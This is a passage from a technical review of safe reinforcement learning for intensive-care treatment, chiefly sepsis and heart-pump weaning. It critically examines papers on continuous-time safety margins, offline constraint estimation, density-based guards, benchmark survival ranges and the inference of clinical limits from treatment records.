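Here $\Delta t$ is the time until the next decision, $r$ is the reward collected before then, and $V(s')$ is the value of the patient's state at that decision. The program can then learn what tends to happen when it cannot change a dose for a while. In the trial, though, the time between decisions was random, whereas clinicians usually return sooner to a patient who worries them.

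### Choosing the treatment and the next check together

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, let the policy choose how long to wait as well as how to treat. It can make at most $K$ checks, and each wait must lie between a minimum and a maximum. The safety requirement covers every moment of treatment:

$$P\big(g(x_t)\le 0\ \text{for all } t\in[0,T]\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

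where $x_t$ is the patient's state at time $t$, $T$ is the end of treatment and $g$ is a measure of danger that is zero or less when the patient is safe. For a lactate limit of 8.5 mmol/L, $g$ is lactate minus 8.5.

The program has no readings between checks, so it cannot test this requirement directly. Instead, the method tightens the limit at each check by the furthest the patient could drift before the next one. If the wait is $\tau$, the state $x_k$ at check $k$ must satisfy

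$$g(x_k)+L\left[\,b\,\frac{e^{\lambda\tau}-1}{\lambda}+c\,e^{\lambda\tau}\,\bar W\right]\le 0$$

The term in square brackets is the drift, which starts at speed $b$ and accelerates at rate $\lambda$. $\bar W$ is an upper bound on the random disturbances that build up during the wait, and $c$ is the patient's sensitivity to them. $L$ converts a change in the patient's state into the largest change it could cause in $g$.

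If we consider only lactate, $L$ is 1. We also ignore the disturbances and assume that, in the worst case, lactate starts rising by 0.25 mmol/L an hour and $\lambda$ is 0.1 per hour. Lactate could then rise by 1.2 in four hours, so a patient who will wait four hours must have a lactate of at most 7.3 now to stay within the limit of 8.5. It could rise by 5.8 in 12 hours, so a patient who will wait that long must start at 2.7 or below. A patient with a lactate of 6 could reach the limit in just under seven hours. The policy must schedule the next check before then or, if another treatment would slow the rise, choose that treatment.

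### Dividing the risk among the checks

Random disturbances have no certain upper bound in most patients, so the method accepts a small probability of failure during each wait. The guarantee can fail in two ways. The patient may already be over the tightened limit at the check, or the disturbances may turn out larger than $\bar W$. If each has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, the risk is at most $2\varepsilon$ for one wait and $2K\varepsilon$ for the whole treatment. To keep the total within $\alpha$, the method requires

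$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\alpha}{2K}$$

With at most 8 checks and a total risk of 5 per cent, $\varepsilon$ is $0.05/16$, or 0.3125 per cent.

The margin required depends on what is known about the disturbances. If extreme values are no more common than under a bell curve, $\bar W$ is the average plus 3.4 standard deviations. If only the average is known, $\bar W$ has to be 320 times the average, which would probably rule out every useful treatment. Using 20 checks instead of 8 reduces $\varepsilon$ to 0.125 per cent, but this raises the 3.4 only to 3.7. More frequent checks therefore increase the margin slightly by dividing the risk further, but reduce it much more by shortening the drift.

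### Eight checks in four days of simulated sepsis

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a simulator built from the record of one MIMIC-III patient with sepsis. The treatments, the reward and the 96-hour course are much the same as in MedGym. Eight equally spaced checks are 12 hours apart. Policies that also set the timing can leave from half an hour to 36 hours between checks.

Each policy was tested in 500 simulated runs, with more random noise than in training. A run counted as safe if lactate stayed below 8.5 mmol/L from hour 20 on. Only the first two methods in the table use a safety constraint. PCPO is a projection method of the kind described earlier, and SAC is another standard learning method.

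| Method | Timing of checks | Safe runs (%) | Mean lactate (mmol/L) | Mean SOFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | chosen | 100.0 | 6.23 | 7.85 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | equal | 0.6 | 8.53 | 8.15 |
| PCPO | chosen | 99.6 | 5.83 | 7.92 |
| PCPO | equal | 4.6 | 7.85 | 8.06 |
| SAC | chosen | 25.8 | 6.60 | 8.92 |
| SAC | equal | 0.0 | 8.24 | 8.25 |
| TRPO | chosen | 3.2 | 9.75 | 8.59 |
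| TRPO | equal | 0.2 | 8.54 | 8.08 |

In this simulator, combining a constraint with free timing almost always kept lactate below the bound, while neither was enough alone. One likely reason is that free timing allows more early decisions. A policy with equal spacing has acted only twice by hour 20, at the start and at hour 12, while a policy with free timing can use several of its checks early and wait longer once the patient is stable.

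Checking every 12 hours is also a weak comparison, since even the usual sepsis programs decide every four hours. With 10 equally spaced checks, constrained policy optimisation was safe in a moderate share of runs. With chosen timing, it was almost perfectly safe at some cost limits but clearly less safe at others.

The score leaves out the first 20 hours, although the theorem guarantees safety from the first moment. This is understandable, because the policies had to bring lactate down below 8.5 during treatment, and a score that included the start would have counted them as unsafe for a problem they didn't cause. But the omission matters, because the score doesn't measure how high lactate went, or for how long, during most of the first day, when a patient with severe sepsis may be in the greatest danger.

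The bound is lenient, since a run in which lactate stayed at 8 mmol/L for three days would count as safe. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that doctors regard lactate above 2 mmol/L as abnormal and that mortality is significantly higher above 4, the limit in MedGym.

### How much of the theory did the simulation test?

The 100 per cent result does not confirm the theorem, because the experiment replaced the theorem's central part, a margin that depends on the length of the wait, with a constant margin. Wang and colleagues made this change because training became unstable with the varying margin. With 8 checks, the working limit was 2.9 mmol/L, which is 5.6 mmol/L below the bound. They regard the constant margin as a cautious substitute, but it means that the time allowed before the next check no longer depends on how sick the patient is. A lactate of 2.5 mmol/L passes whether the next check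 is planned for half an hour later or 36 hours later.

The policy does not seem to have met the working limit either, since mean lactate under it was 6.23. Constrained policy optimisation limits an average cost rather than a probability, and the published training settings include no value for $\varepsilon$. The division of risk among the checks therefore remains a theoretical result.

Wang and colleagues also describe how to estimate the margin from patient records by comparing the patient's state at the start and end of each wait. This comparison can miss the harm the method is meant to prevent. In the blood pressure example, the readings at 08:00 and 12:00 differ by 1 mm Hg, although the pressure fell by 23 mm Hg in between. Wang and colleagues call the comparison a practical approximation and suggest using the largest deviation during the wait instead. That would require frequent measurements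 in the records, which seldom exist for lactate.

Each method produced only one policy for a given number of checks, so the 500 runs vary the random noise but not the training. With no failures in 500 runs, the policy's true failure rate in that simulator is probably below 0.6 per cent. The sensitivity to the cost limit suggests that a second policy trained in the same way might behave differently.

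The simulated patient's state also leaves out blood pressure. It includes only bilirubin, consciousness, urine output, lactate and two measures of oxygen, and in the simulator's basic equations vasopressors raise lactate. Giving almost no vasopressor is therefore an easy way to score well, and in a test with 12 checks the policies from constrained policy optimisation gave almost none with either kind of timing. In a real patient with septic shock, this could leave dangerously low blood pressure untreated while the program recorded no violation.

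Another experiment used simulators built from groups of similar patients, with PCPO and TRPO as the learning methods. Every policy, even those with equally spaced checks, stayed below 8.5 mmol/L, so Wang and colleagues lowered the test limit to 3.5 mmol/L. PCPO with chosen timing still had high safety rates at that limit, regardless of the number of checks. These results are some evidence that the approach works for more than one patient, but they also show that the gap between 100 and 0.6 per cent depends heavily on which patient the simulator represents.

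## Can constraints be enforced when only past patient records are available?

Patient records show what happened when doctors chose the treatments. A program that learns only from these records has to estimate whether a new policy would satisfy a safety constraint, and it has little evidence where the policy's choices differ from the doctors'.

A constraint can make this problem worse. Suppose doctors gave a standard drug to 2,000 patients and 6 per cent were harmed. They also tried 20 other drugs on five patients each, and each of these drugs has a true harm rate of 20 per cent. The chance that all five patients escape harm is $0.8^5$, or 33 per cent, so six or seven of the 20 drugs will probably show no harm in the records. A program that must keep harm below 5 per cent rejects the standard drug and picks one of those. Its choice meets the constraint according to the records, but the true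 rate of harm rises from 6 to 20 per cent.

### Estimating the cost of a policy nobody has used

The weighting method from the diabetes trial divides each matching patient's harm by the chance of receiving that treatment. In a trial, the randomisation fixes this chance, but with hospital records the program has to estimate it from the doctors' behaviour. If doctors gave a treatment to 1 per cent of similar patients and the program estimates 2 per cent, each matching patient's harm is multiplied by 50 instead of 100. *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) rejected weighting partly for this reason. The weights are largest for rare treatments, whose probability is also the hardest to estimate.

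The program can instead learn a model of the patient from the records and run the new policy in that model, which avoids the weights. However, the model makes a prediction for every dose, including doses that no patient received, and a prediction based on no records looks the same as one based on thousands.

Multiplier methods normally need a new cost estimate every time they adjust the multiplier. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe such estimates as highly unstable and train without them. They combine reward and cost into one number,

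$$r'=r-\lambda\,\big(c-(1-\gamma)\,d\big)$$

where the last term spreads the limit $d$ over the course so that its discounted total is exactly $d$. The program then picks $\lambda$ from a few fixed values by trial and error. Two values were enough for good results on a standard set of control tasks, none of them medical. This removes one source of instability, but it cannot supply missing information. The proof behind the method includes an error term that depends on how well the data cover the best policy.

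### Familiar treatments can lead to unfamiliar states

GLUCOSE uses conservative Q-learning to steer away from unfamiliar doses. The same method would also make a program less likely to choose one of the 20 rare drugs, but it checks only one treatment at a time.

A policy can choose a common treatment at every step and still bring patients to a state that few past patients reached. Suppose doctors give a litre of fluid in 30 per cent of four-hour steps, whatever they gave before. A policy that gives a litre six times in a row takes every patient to six litres in 24 hours. Only $0.3^6$ of the doctors' patients, or 0.07 per cent, would have had that course, which is about 14 patients in a set of 18,923. The values learned for such patients are therefore mostly guesswork. This is Yan and colleagues' main argument against methods that restrict only the treatments. According to Guo, Zhou and colleagues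 (2025), in *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a policy that meets unfamiliar states or actions may break its safety limits or become far too cautious.

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, penalises unusual combinations of patient state and treatment. For each recorded pair, the method calculates the average distance to the ten nearest pairs and subtracts a penalty from the reward if that distance is large. The 30 per cent of pairs with the closest neighbours carry no penalty. The program calculates the penalties in advance and only for recorded pairs, so they discourage rare choices that doctors made but do not apply to states that only the new policy would reach.

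On sepsis records from MIMIC-III, Wanjari's policy agreed with the doctors on 64 per cent of treatments, compared with 69 per cent for the same method without the penalty. With the penalty, vasopressor doses also differed slightly more from the doctors' doses. In the last few steps of a stay, agreement rose from 75 to 86 per cent. Wanjari treats this as evidence for the method, but matching the doctors' last decisions for a patient who died does not show that those decisions were good.

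### Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning

Yan and colleagues set a separate limit on departures from the records, which applies over the whole course of treatment. Their method combines a model of the patient, a detector for unfamiliar situations, and constrained policy optimisation, the method described earlier that takes small steps within the limit.

The state has 13 features. Age, gender and whether the patient had been in intensive care before are fixed. The other ten cover ventilation, oxygen, consciousness, bilirubin, urine output and the total fluid given. Every four hours the policy chooses an amount of fluid and a maximum vasopressor dose, both on continuous scales. The patient model finds the most similar cases in the records and predicts the next state from what happened to them.

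The reward is 1 divided by the SOFA score, which puts little weight on progress in the sickest patients. A fall from 12 to 11 adds 0.008 to the reward, while a fall from 2 to 1 adds 0.5.

The guard draws a boundary around the recorded pairs of state and treatment. In the theoretical version, the boundary comes from a polynomial $q_\theta$ that solves

$$\min_\theta\ \text{volume of }\{x: q_\theta(x)\le 1\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\{q_\theta(x_i)>1\}\le\alpha_c$$

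Each $x_i$ is one of the $N$ recorded pairs, and $\alpha_c$ is the share of them that may lie outside. With a single measurement and a simple polynomial, the solution is the shortest interval that contains, for example, 95 per cent of the recorded values. Higher-degree polynomials allow more complicated shapes.

Fitting such a polynomial to more than fifty thousand pairs takes too much computation, so the experiments use an estimate of how densely the records cover each point:

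$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}K_h(x-x_i)$$

where $K_h$ is a small bump centred on each record. The program sets a threshold so that a chosen share of the recorded pairs fall below it, and then treats every pair below the threshold as unfamiliar. By construction, some of the doctors' own decisions count as unfamiliar too.

A very unusual dose may still pass if the patient is very typical, because the dose supplies only two of the 15 numbers in each pair. If all 15 are on comparable scales, a dose two standard deviations from its neighbours adds as much to the squared distance as differences of one standard deviation in four of the patient's measurements.

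The policy then has to solve

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{oxygen}}(\pi)\le d_1,\quad J_{\text{urine}}(\pi)\le d_2,\quad J_{\text{guard}}(\pi)\le d_3$$

with every quantity calculated in the learned model. The first two costs measure failures to keep oxygen saturation at 92 per cent or above and urine output at 0.5 mL per kilogram an hour or above. The third is the discounted number of unfamiliar steps, and a low limit on it keeps down the chance that a course ever leaves the records. The clinical limits depend on the model being right about oxygen and urine, which is only plausible near the records. The guard keeps the policy near the records but has no information about which states are dangerous.

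### What the guarantee requires

Yan and colleagues prove that if the limits include a large enough margin for error, the resulting policy is safe for real patients with probability at least $1-2\beta-4\delta$. Here $\beta$ is the allowed chance of going outside what the records cover within the horizon, and $\delta$ is the chance that the data are misleading. If $\beta$ is 5 per cent and $\delta$ is 1 per cent, the probability of safety is at least 86 per cent.

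The proof assumes that patients' responses vary smoothly with their state and treatment. It also assumes that the density of records never falls below some minimum within the familiar region. Yan and colleagues call the second assumption strong in general but reasonable for offline learning, since a program should ignore regions with almost no data.

According to the theorem for the polynomial guard, the chance that the guard's region extends outside the true one is at most $\exp(-2N^2(\alpha_c-\alpha))$, where $N$ is the number of recorded pairs and $\alpha$ is a share slightly smaller than $\alpha_c$. If the two shares differ by 0.01, 13 pairs would give 95 per cent confidence. That cannot be right, because even the simplest solid shape in 15 dimensions has 16 corners. The theorem seems to square $N$ instead of the difference between the shares. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound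 for averages of this kind, has $N(\alpha_c-\alpha)^2$ in the exponent and would require about 15,000 independent pairs. MIMIC-III has enough records for that, though steps from the same patient are not independent. The theorem also covers only the polynomial guard, not the density estimate that the experiments used.

The margin for error is a bigger obstacle. One part of it allows for whatever happens after the horizon $H$:

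$$\varepsilon_H=\frac{\gamma^{H+1}(2-\gamma)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,c_{\max}$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step. In the earlier example of 72 hours of sepsis treatment, with $H=17$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the margin is about 8,400 times $c_{\max}$, although the largest possible total cost is only 100 times $c_{\max}$. Subtracting this margin would put every limit far below zero, and no policy could meet it.

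A discount factor of 0.8 would shrink the margin to 11 per cent of the largest total, but the argument that links the guard's cost to the whole course holds only when the factor is close to 1. At 0.99, the policy would have to stay within the records for 688 steps, nearly four months, to shrink the margin to a tenth of that total.

Another part of the margin covers errors in the patient model and depends on a density estimate in 28 dimensions. With bumps half a standard deviation wide, it would take about 80 billion recorded steps to reduce the sampling error in that formula to 0.1, before multiplying by the other constants. The theorem explains why staying near the data should help, but does not give a usable level of safety for a sepsis policy trained on MIMIC-III.

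### The test on 18,923 intensive-care stays

Yan and colleagues split 18,923 MIMIC-III sepsis stays 60/20/20 into training, validation and test sets, and repeated this with five random seeds. They compared learning methods with and without the guard. TRPO is the unconstrained counterpart of constrained policy optimisation. Two sets of doses agree if they differ by less than a fixed amount. The last column shows how much the fluid dose changed from one step to the next.

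| Method | Agreement with clinicians (%) | Estimated mortality (%) | Change in fluid dose (clinicians = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, with guard | 54.9 | 1.38 | 1.0 |
| Constrained, no guard | 0.004 | none | 76 |
| TRPO, with guard | 57.1 | 2.32 | 1.5 |
| TRPO, no guard | 0.004 | none | 258 |
| Conservative Q-learning, with guard | 90.9 | 5.53 | 0.2 |
| Conservative Q-learning, no guard | 78.9 | 4.86 | 0.8 |
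| Clinicians | | 6.32 | 1.0 |

The constrained program without a guard most clearly shows the problem described at the start of this section. Its treatment choices almost never matched the doctors', and its fluid doses swung 76 times as much as theirs. Its simulated patients became so unstable that the researchers could not estimate mortality. Yet in the learned model it reduced the number of states with low oxygen or low urine output. The safety costs improved because the policy had led to situations where the model's predictions were meaningless.

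With the guard, the same program chose doses that might look familiar to doctors. This is good evidence that a constraint learned from records needs something to keep the policy near the data. In all five runs, charts of the visited states show the unguarded policies drifting away from the recorded patients while the guarded ones stayed among them.

The evidence for the clinical limits is weaker. Compared with the clinicians' care, the program with both the guard and the limits had 49.8 per cent fewer states with low oxygen and 19.6 per cent fewer with low urine output. But TRPO with the guard and no clinical limits reduced low urine output by 19.0 per cent, so most of the improvement in urine output seems to come from the guard. Conservative Q-learning with the guard but no oxygen limit reduced low oxygen by 59.4 per cent, although it made low urine output more common.

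### How far to trust an estimated mortality of 1.38 per cent

Yan and colleagues' main result, which they kept in the final NeurIPS version, is a 78 per cent reduction in estimated mortality. No patient received the treatments the policy chose. The researchers started from real patients in the test set, let the policy choose the doses and used a nearest-neighbour model to predict what would happen next. A patient counted as dead only if the simulation reached a dead state before it ended, so any later death would count as survival.

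The program trained in a model of the same kind, so the test cannot reveal errors that the two models share. The evaluation model was also trained on the complete dataset, which includes the test patients. Its predictions may also be too optimistic, because Yan and colleagues describe it as predicting the most likely next state, and even a very sick patient will most likely be alive four hours later. The clinicians' figure of 6.32 per cent does not vary across the five runs, which suggests that it is the real death rate, in which case the comparison is between real deaths and simulated ones. A fairer test would run the clinicians' doses through the model and check that it returned about 6.32 per cent.

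Taken literally, the result means that different doses of fluid and vasopressor would have prevented almost four in five deaths. That is hard to believe because many patients with sepsis die of the infection itself or of other illnesses.

Confounding could produce much of the gain. The 13 features include neither blood pressure nor lactate, although low blood pressure is the main reason for giving vasopressors. Suppose two groups of equal size look identical on the recorded features. In one group, blood pressure is 50 mm Hg, doctors give a vasopressor and 30 per cent die, whereas 45 per cent would have died without it. In the other, blood pressure is 75 mm Hg, doctors give no vasopressor and 5 per cent die. A model without blood pressure would predict 30 per cent mortality with the drug and 5 per cent without it. A program that used these predictions to choose treatment would withhold the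 drug from everyone. True mortality would rise from 17.5 to 25 per cent, while the model would predict a fall to 5 per cent. The guard could not prevent this, because giving and withholding the drug are both common for patients with these features.

A similar doubt applies to the reduction in low oxygen. The policy controls only fluid and vasopressors, not the ventilator, and too much fluid can make breathing worse. Because the model predicts the next state from similar patients, its predictions also reflect how their doctors used the ventilator, and the policy may get credit for those decisions.

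Yan and colleagues defend relying on records by arguing that doctors' individual decisions are safe even if their long-term strategy is not the best, but other studies of such records give reason to doubt this. Festor and colleagues found that clinicians often left very low blood pressure untreated, and a guard based on frequency would accept all of those decisions, whether or not they were justified. *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* describes retrospective treatment data as dominated by suboptimal examples. Only the clinical limits can rule out a common but dangerous practice, and here they cover only oxygen and urine.

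The guard can also block good treatment. It would have stopped the Medicaid program from recommending substance-use support so often. That protects patients if the predicted benefit was an error, but if care teams were missing a common problem, the program would repeat their mistake. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may prevent the discovery of new treatment strategies.

### Weaning patients from a heart pump

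Tumay and colleagues use density as a penalty, without a separate limit. Their patients are in cardiogenic shock, meaning the heart pumps too little blood for the organs. A small pump inside the heart does part of the heart's work, at a power level from 2 to 9. As the patient recovers, doctors lower the level step by step before removing the pump. The manufacturer suggests going down two levels at a time and checking for deterioration, but practice varies considerably between teams.

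The records cover 379 patients, for 65.5 hours on average. The program sees 12 signals from the pump, including blood pressure and heart rate, and chooses the power level. Its reward combines healthy readings, a penalty for abrupt changes and a bonus for lowering the level while the patient is stable. The learning method then adjusts this reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,\big(\tau-\log \hat p(s,a)\big)$$

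where $\hat p$ is the density of similar records and $\tau$ is a threshold. If $\tau$ is −10, a choice with a log density of −13 loses $3\lambda$. One with a log density of −8 gains $2\lambda$, so familiar choices earn a bonus. Two familiar steps more than pay for one very unfamiliar step, which a constraint on the chance of ever leaving the data would still count as a violation.

Tumay and colleagues chose density because some earlier methods penalise every uncertain prediction. A patient's response can be uncertain because few similar patients exist, or because responses vary widely even among thousands of similar patients. Only the first is a reason for a penalty. To test this, they generated artificial records and added random noise to 80 per cent of the transitions. Reward fell by 10.6 per cent for MOPO, a method that penalises all uncertainty, and by 0.08 per cent for the density method.

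The next table shows the results after training on real records. A transformer model of the patient, which the researchers call a digital twin, simulated six hours of treatment under each policy.

| Policy | Reward for healthy readings | Abrupt changes | Weaning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Copying the clinicians | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| MOPO | 0.373 | 0.984 | 0.042 |
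| Support value regularisation | 0.530 | 0.599 | 0.166 |
| Density penalty | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

The density penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest abrupt changes. Its advantage in reward is uncertain because the standard deviations were 0.106 for the density penalty and 0.152 for support value regularisation, which penalises values outside the data. Copying the clinicians gave the best weaning score but the worst reward, which suggests that it reduced pump support too readily.

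The test is least reliable for unstable patients with the pump at a low level, where it matters most. Tumay and colleagues show that few such records exist, presumably because doctors avoid that combination, yet a model needs them to predict what happens when weaning fails. The simulations also end after six hours, so they cannot show whether a patient later needed the pump again. Many of these patients also receive drugs or surgery that the program has no record of, and a high density of records does not correct for that. Intensive-care doctors had yet to review the paper's definitions of stability and successful weaning.

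### When stays have different lengths

Most of these programs limit each patient's record to a fixed window of time. In *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Tu, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticise recent clinical models for using short, fixed-length series, and work with variable-length episodes with sparse rewards. With a 72-hour window around the start of sepsis, a patient who dies on the sixth day is counted as alive at the end, and any harm that appears after the window closes is left out.

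When each patient's whole stay is kept, stays vary in length, so a limit on the number of unsafe steps can give a different result from a limit on their share. Suppose one patient stays for 10 steps and is unsafe at one of them, while another stays for 60 steps and is unsafe at three. Under a limit of two unsafe steps per patient, the first passes and the second fails. Under a limit of 7 per cent of steps, the results are reversed, because the first patient is unsafe 10 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent. A limit on the number is stricter for patients who need longer care, while a limit on the share allows them more unsafe steps in total.

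Long stays also make learning from records harder. A single reward at the end has to account for more decisions, a learned model's errors have more steps to accumulate, and the policy is more likely to go beyond what the records cover at some point. A safeguard with the same overall limit for every patient would therefore have to be much stricter at each step for those who stay longest.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Zhang and Mi, 2026) combines constrained offline learning with a second safety filter that runs when the policy is in use. Yan and colleagues regard real-time corrections as infeasible in medicine, but with hours between decisions, a hospital would have time to check a dose before a nurse gives it. The check could also use information that the training data lacked, such as the patient's current blood pressure.

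### Reporting a range of results

When records cannot show what a treatment does, researchers can report the range of results that the records allow. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) reports this range for ICU-Sepsis, a widely used simulator built from MIMIC-III. The simulator has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, or 17,825 state-treatment pairs. Doctors chose the treatment more than 20 times in only 2,238 of these pairs, about three treatments per state, and the simulator's outcomes for the rest are assumptions.

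By default, it assumes that an unsupported treatment works like the average of the supported ones in the same state. Its software also offers a rule under which every unsupported treatment leads to death. A policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78.0 per cent under the first rule, about the same as the clinicians' rate, and 0.8 per cent under the second.

The two rules can serve as the ends of a range. Suppose that in some state 80 per cent of patients survive with treatment A and 70 per cent with treatment B, while treatment C has too few records to estimate survival. Policy 1 gives A to 80 per cent of patients and C to the other 20 per cent. If everyone on C dies, overall survival is 64 per cent. If C's survival rate is the average of A's and B's, it is 79 per cent. If everyone on C survives, it is 84 per cent.

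Policy 2 gives A to everyone, so its survival rate is 80 per cent. It beats policy 1 as long as C is no better than the average of A and B, an assumption that Alif and colleagues call "no hidden benefit". Without that assumption, policy 1's survival rate could be as high as 84 per cent, so the records don't show which policy is better. A third policy, which gives B to everyone, has a survival rate of 70 per cent. That is within policy 1's range even with the assumption, so the records don't show which of those two is better either.

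For undiscounted survival, the general test says that policy 2 is better than policy 1 if

$$J_{\text{low}}(\pi_2)>J_{\text{mean}}(\pi_1)+\kappa\,\big[J_{\text{high}}(\pi_1)-J_{\text{mean}}(\pi_1)\big]$$

where the three values of $J$ are survival under the death rule, under the average rule and if unsupported treatments always save the patient. At $\kappa=0$ the test assumes no hidden benefit, and at $\kappa=1$ it assumes nothing about the unsupported treatments. In the example, policy 2 stays ahead until $\kappa$ reaches $(80-79)/(84-79)$, or 0.2. The claim therefore fails if C has more than a fifth of the largest possible hidden benefit.

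The ranges for some of the policies on ICU-Sepsis are as follows. BCQ is a standard offline learning method.

| Policy | Patients given any unsupported treatment (%) | Lowest survival (%) | Highest, no hidden benefit (%) | Highest possible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy with supported treatments only | 0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| BCQ, supported treatments only | 0 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
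| BCQ, unrestricted | 13.3 | 70.5 | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| Clinicians | 47.6 | 41.6 | 78.2 | 89.2 |
| Random | 98.9 | 0.8 | 78.0 | 99.7 |

Policies that use only supported treatments each have a single value, so researchers can compare them with each other whatever outcomes are simulated for rare treatments. The best of them also beats unrestricted BCQ without any assumption, because 87.5 is more than 83.8. It beats the clinicians only if rare treatments have no hidden benefit, and no other policy in the study beats them without that assumption. The clinicians' range is wide partly because the simulator discards the results of any treatment with 20 or fewer examples in a state, even though their patients' real outcomes are in MIMIC-III.

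Alif and colleagues trained policies with 20 methods and compared them in pairs. When at least one policy in a pair used unsupported treatments, the records were enough to decide 6.6 per cent of the comparisons without the assumption and 46.3 per cent with it. Half of the claims that needed the assumption failed once the hidden benefit reached 9 per cent of its maximum, which a ranking based on the default rule alone does not show.

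Neither rule can show the value of keeping a policy near the data. Under the average rule, for any policy there is another that uses only supported treatments and has exactly the same survival. Under the death rule, an unsupported treatment is never better than a supported one. A program restricted to supported treatments can therefore always match the best possible score, even if the restriction would keep real patients from getting a better treatment.

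The same reasoning gives a rough check on the sepsis results of Yan and colleagues. If their guarded policy went beyond what the records cover in 5 per cent of treatment courses and all those patients died, mortality would rise from 1.38 per cent to as much as 6.38 per cent, slightly above the clinicians' 6.32 per cent. A small chance of going beyond the data could therefore cancel the whole benefit, and this calculation does not account for confounding.

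These ranges assume that the records show the true effects of supported treatments. Alif and colleagues tested the ranges in a sepsis simulator whose true behaviour they knew. When they supplied the true effects of supported treatments, none of the 152,237 settled comparisons was wrong. When they estimated those effects from 2,000 or 10,000 simulated hospital stays, 10.6 per cent of settled comparisons were wrong. Strict confidence limits on the estimates would have prevented the errors, but they made the ranges so wide that no comparison could be settled. When diabetes, which affects the outcome, was removed from the patient's recorded state, 43.7 per cent of the settled comparisons were wrong.

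## Who sets the limits, and can they be inferred from what clinicians do?

Even if a policy stays close to the records, someone still has to decide what counts as danger. Every constraint requires three choices: which quantity to watch, the value at which it becomes dangerous (the threshold), and how much time or how many patients may be beyond that value (the tolerance). Clinical guidelines often give the threshold but rarely the tolerance. The American Diabetes Association is unusual in giving both, because it limits the time a patient's glucose may spend below 70 mg/dL. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign sets an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure but does not specify whether ten minutes or two hours at 60 mm Hg would be acceptable.

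Researchers then have to set the limits themselves. Fang, Liu and Gong (2024), in *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, took two thresholds for sepsis from the medical literature: 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours and a vasopressor dose of 1 microgram per kilogram per minute. Exceeding either adds a penalty, or "cost", of 1 point. For two of their learning programs, the published settings also include a "cost limit" of 10, with no reason given. The programs work on sequences of up to ten steps, so if the limit applies to the total over a sequence, a patient could receive too much fluid at every step without the total exceeding the limit. The fluid threshold, though well sourced, would then have almost no effect.

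A count of violations also treats unequal harms as equal. Fang and colleagues point out that their cost function assigns the same value to 2,001 mL of fluid as to 3,000 mL, and MedGym gives slightly raised lactate the same weight as dangerously low oxygen. One alternative is to multiply how far a value is past its limit by how many minutes it stays there. With a pressure limit of 65 mm Hg, four hours at 64 would score 240 and 20 minutes at 40 would score 500. But this formula also rests on the judgement that 25 minutes at 1 mm Hg below the limit is equivalent to one minute at 25 below.

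Clinicians can use trials and experience to decide where to set a threshold. But how much risk to accept for a better chance of recovery also depends on what the patient wants, which clinicians cannot know from their expertise in sepsis.

### Working out the rule from the behaviour

Festor and colleagues asked experts to name hazardous decisions. *Inverse constrained learning* instead tries to infer the limits from treatment records. It assumes that clinicians pursued a known reward while obeying an unknown constraint, and it looks for treatments that would have earned a high reward but that clinicians avoided.

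The usual model gives each allowed course of treatment $\tau$ a probability that grows with its total reward $R(\tau)$:

$$P(\tau)=\frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'\ \text{allowed}}e^{R(\tau')}}$$

The model assigns forbidden treatments a probability of zero. Suppose a low, a medium and a high dose earn rewards of 1, 2 and 3. If all three are allowed, the model predicts that doctors will choose the high dose 67 per cent of the time. If the high dose is banned, it predicts that 27 per cent of patients will receive the low dose and 73 per cent the medium one. If none of 100 patients received the high dose, a ban would therefore explain the records far better. But if the high dose had a reward of −3, the model would predict its use in only about one in 200 cases even if it were allowed, so its absence would be weak evidence of a ban.

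The inferred limits therefore depend on the reward formula. If the formula credits an ineffective drug with a large benefit, the program will infer a ban even though doctors only saw no point in giving the drug.

Many of these methods compare the clinicians' behaviour with that of a program that explores freely. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) notes that such exploration is often costly or unsafe where safety matters most. A method for hospitals therefore needs another source of examples of unsafe behaviour.

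### The Constraint Transformer

Fang and colleagues' method, the Constraint Transformer, generates the bad examples. It first uses a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots, to process a patient's states and treatments in order. At each step the network summarises the history so far using *attention*, a calculation that gives more weight to the more relevant earlier steps. Two patients with the same blood pressure can therefore have different costs if one has already been on vasopressors for two days.

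The network turns each summary into a cost $c_t$. A second attention layer then gives every step a weight $w_t$, and the cost of the whole course is

$$C(\tau)=\sum_t w_t\,c_t$$

Suppose three steps have costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. With weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the total is 0.68, whereas a plain average would be 0.4. The weights let one critical decision account for most of the total cost of a long stay. But they depend on the complete sequence, so nobody can know a step's final weight until treatment ends.

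The bad examples come from a generative model trained on the same records. One part predicts the next treatment from the patient's history and a target for total future reward, and another predicts the patient's next state and reward. Fang and colleagues set the target higher than the clinicians' results justify and let the model generate ten steps. They reason that treatments chosen to reach an excessive reward will break the rules that clinicians follow.

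Training then adjusts the cost network to make

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\big[\log C(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\big[\log C(\tau)\big]$$

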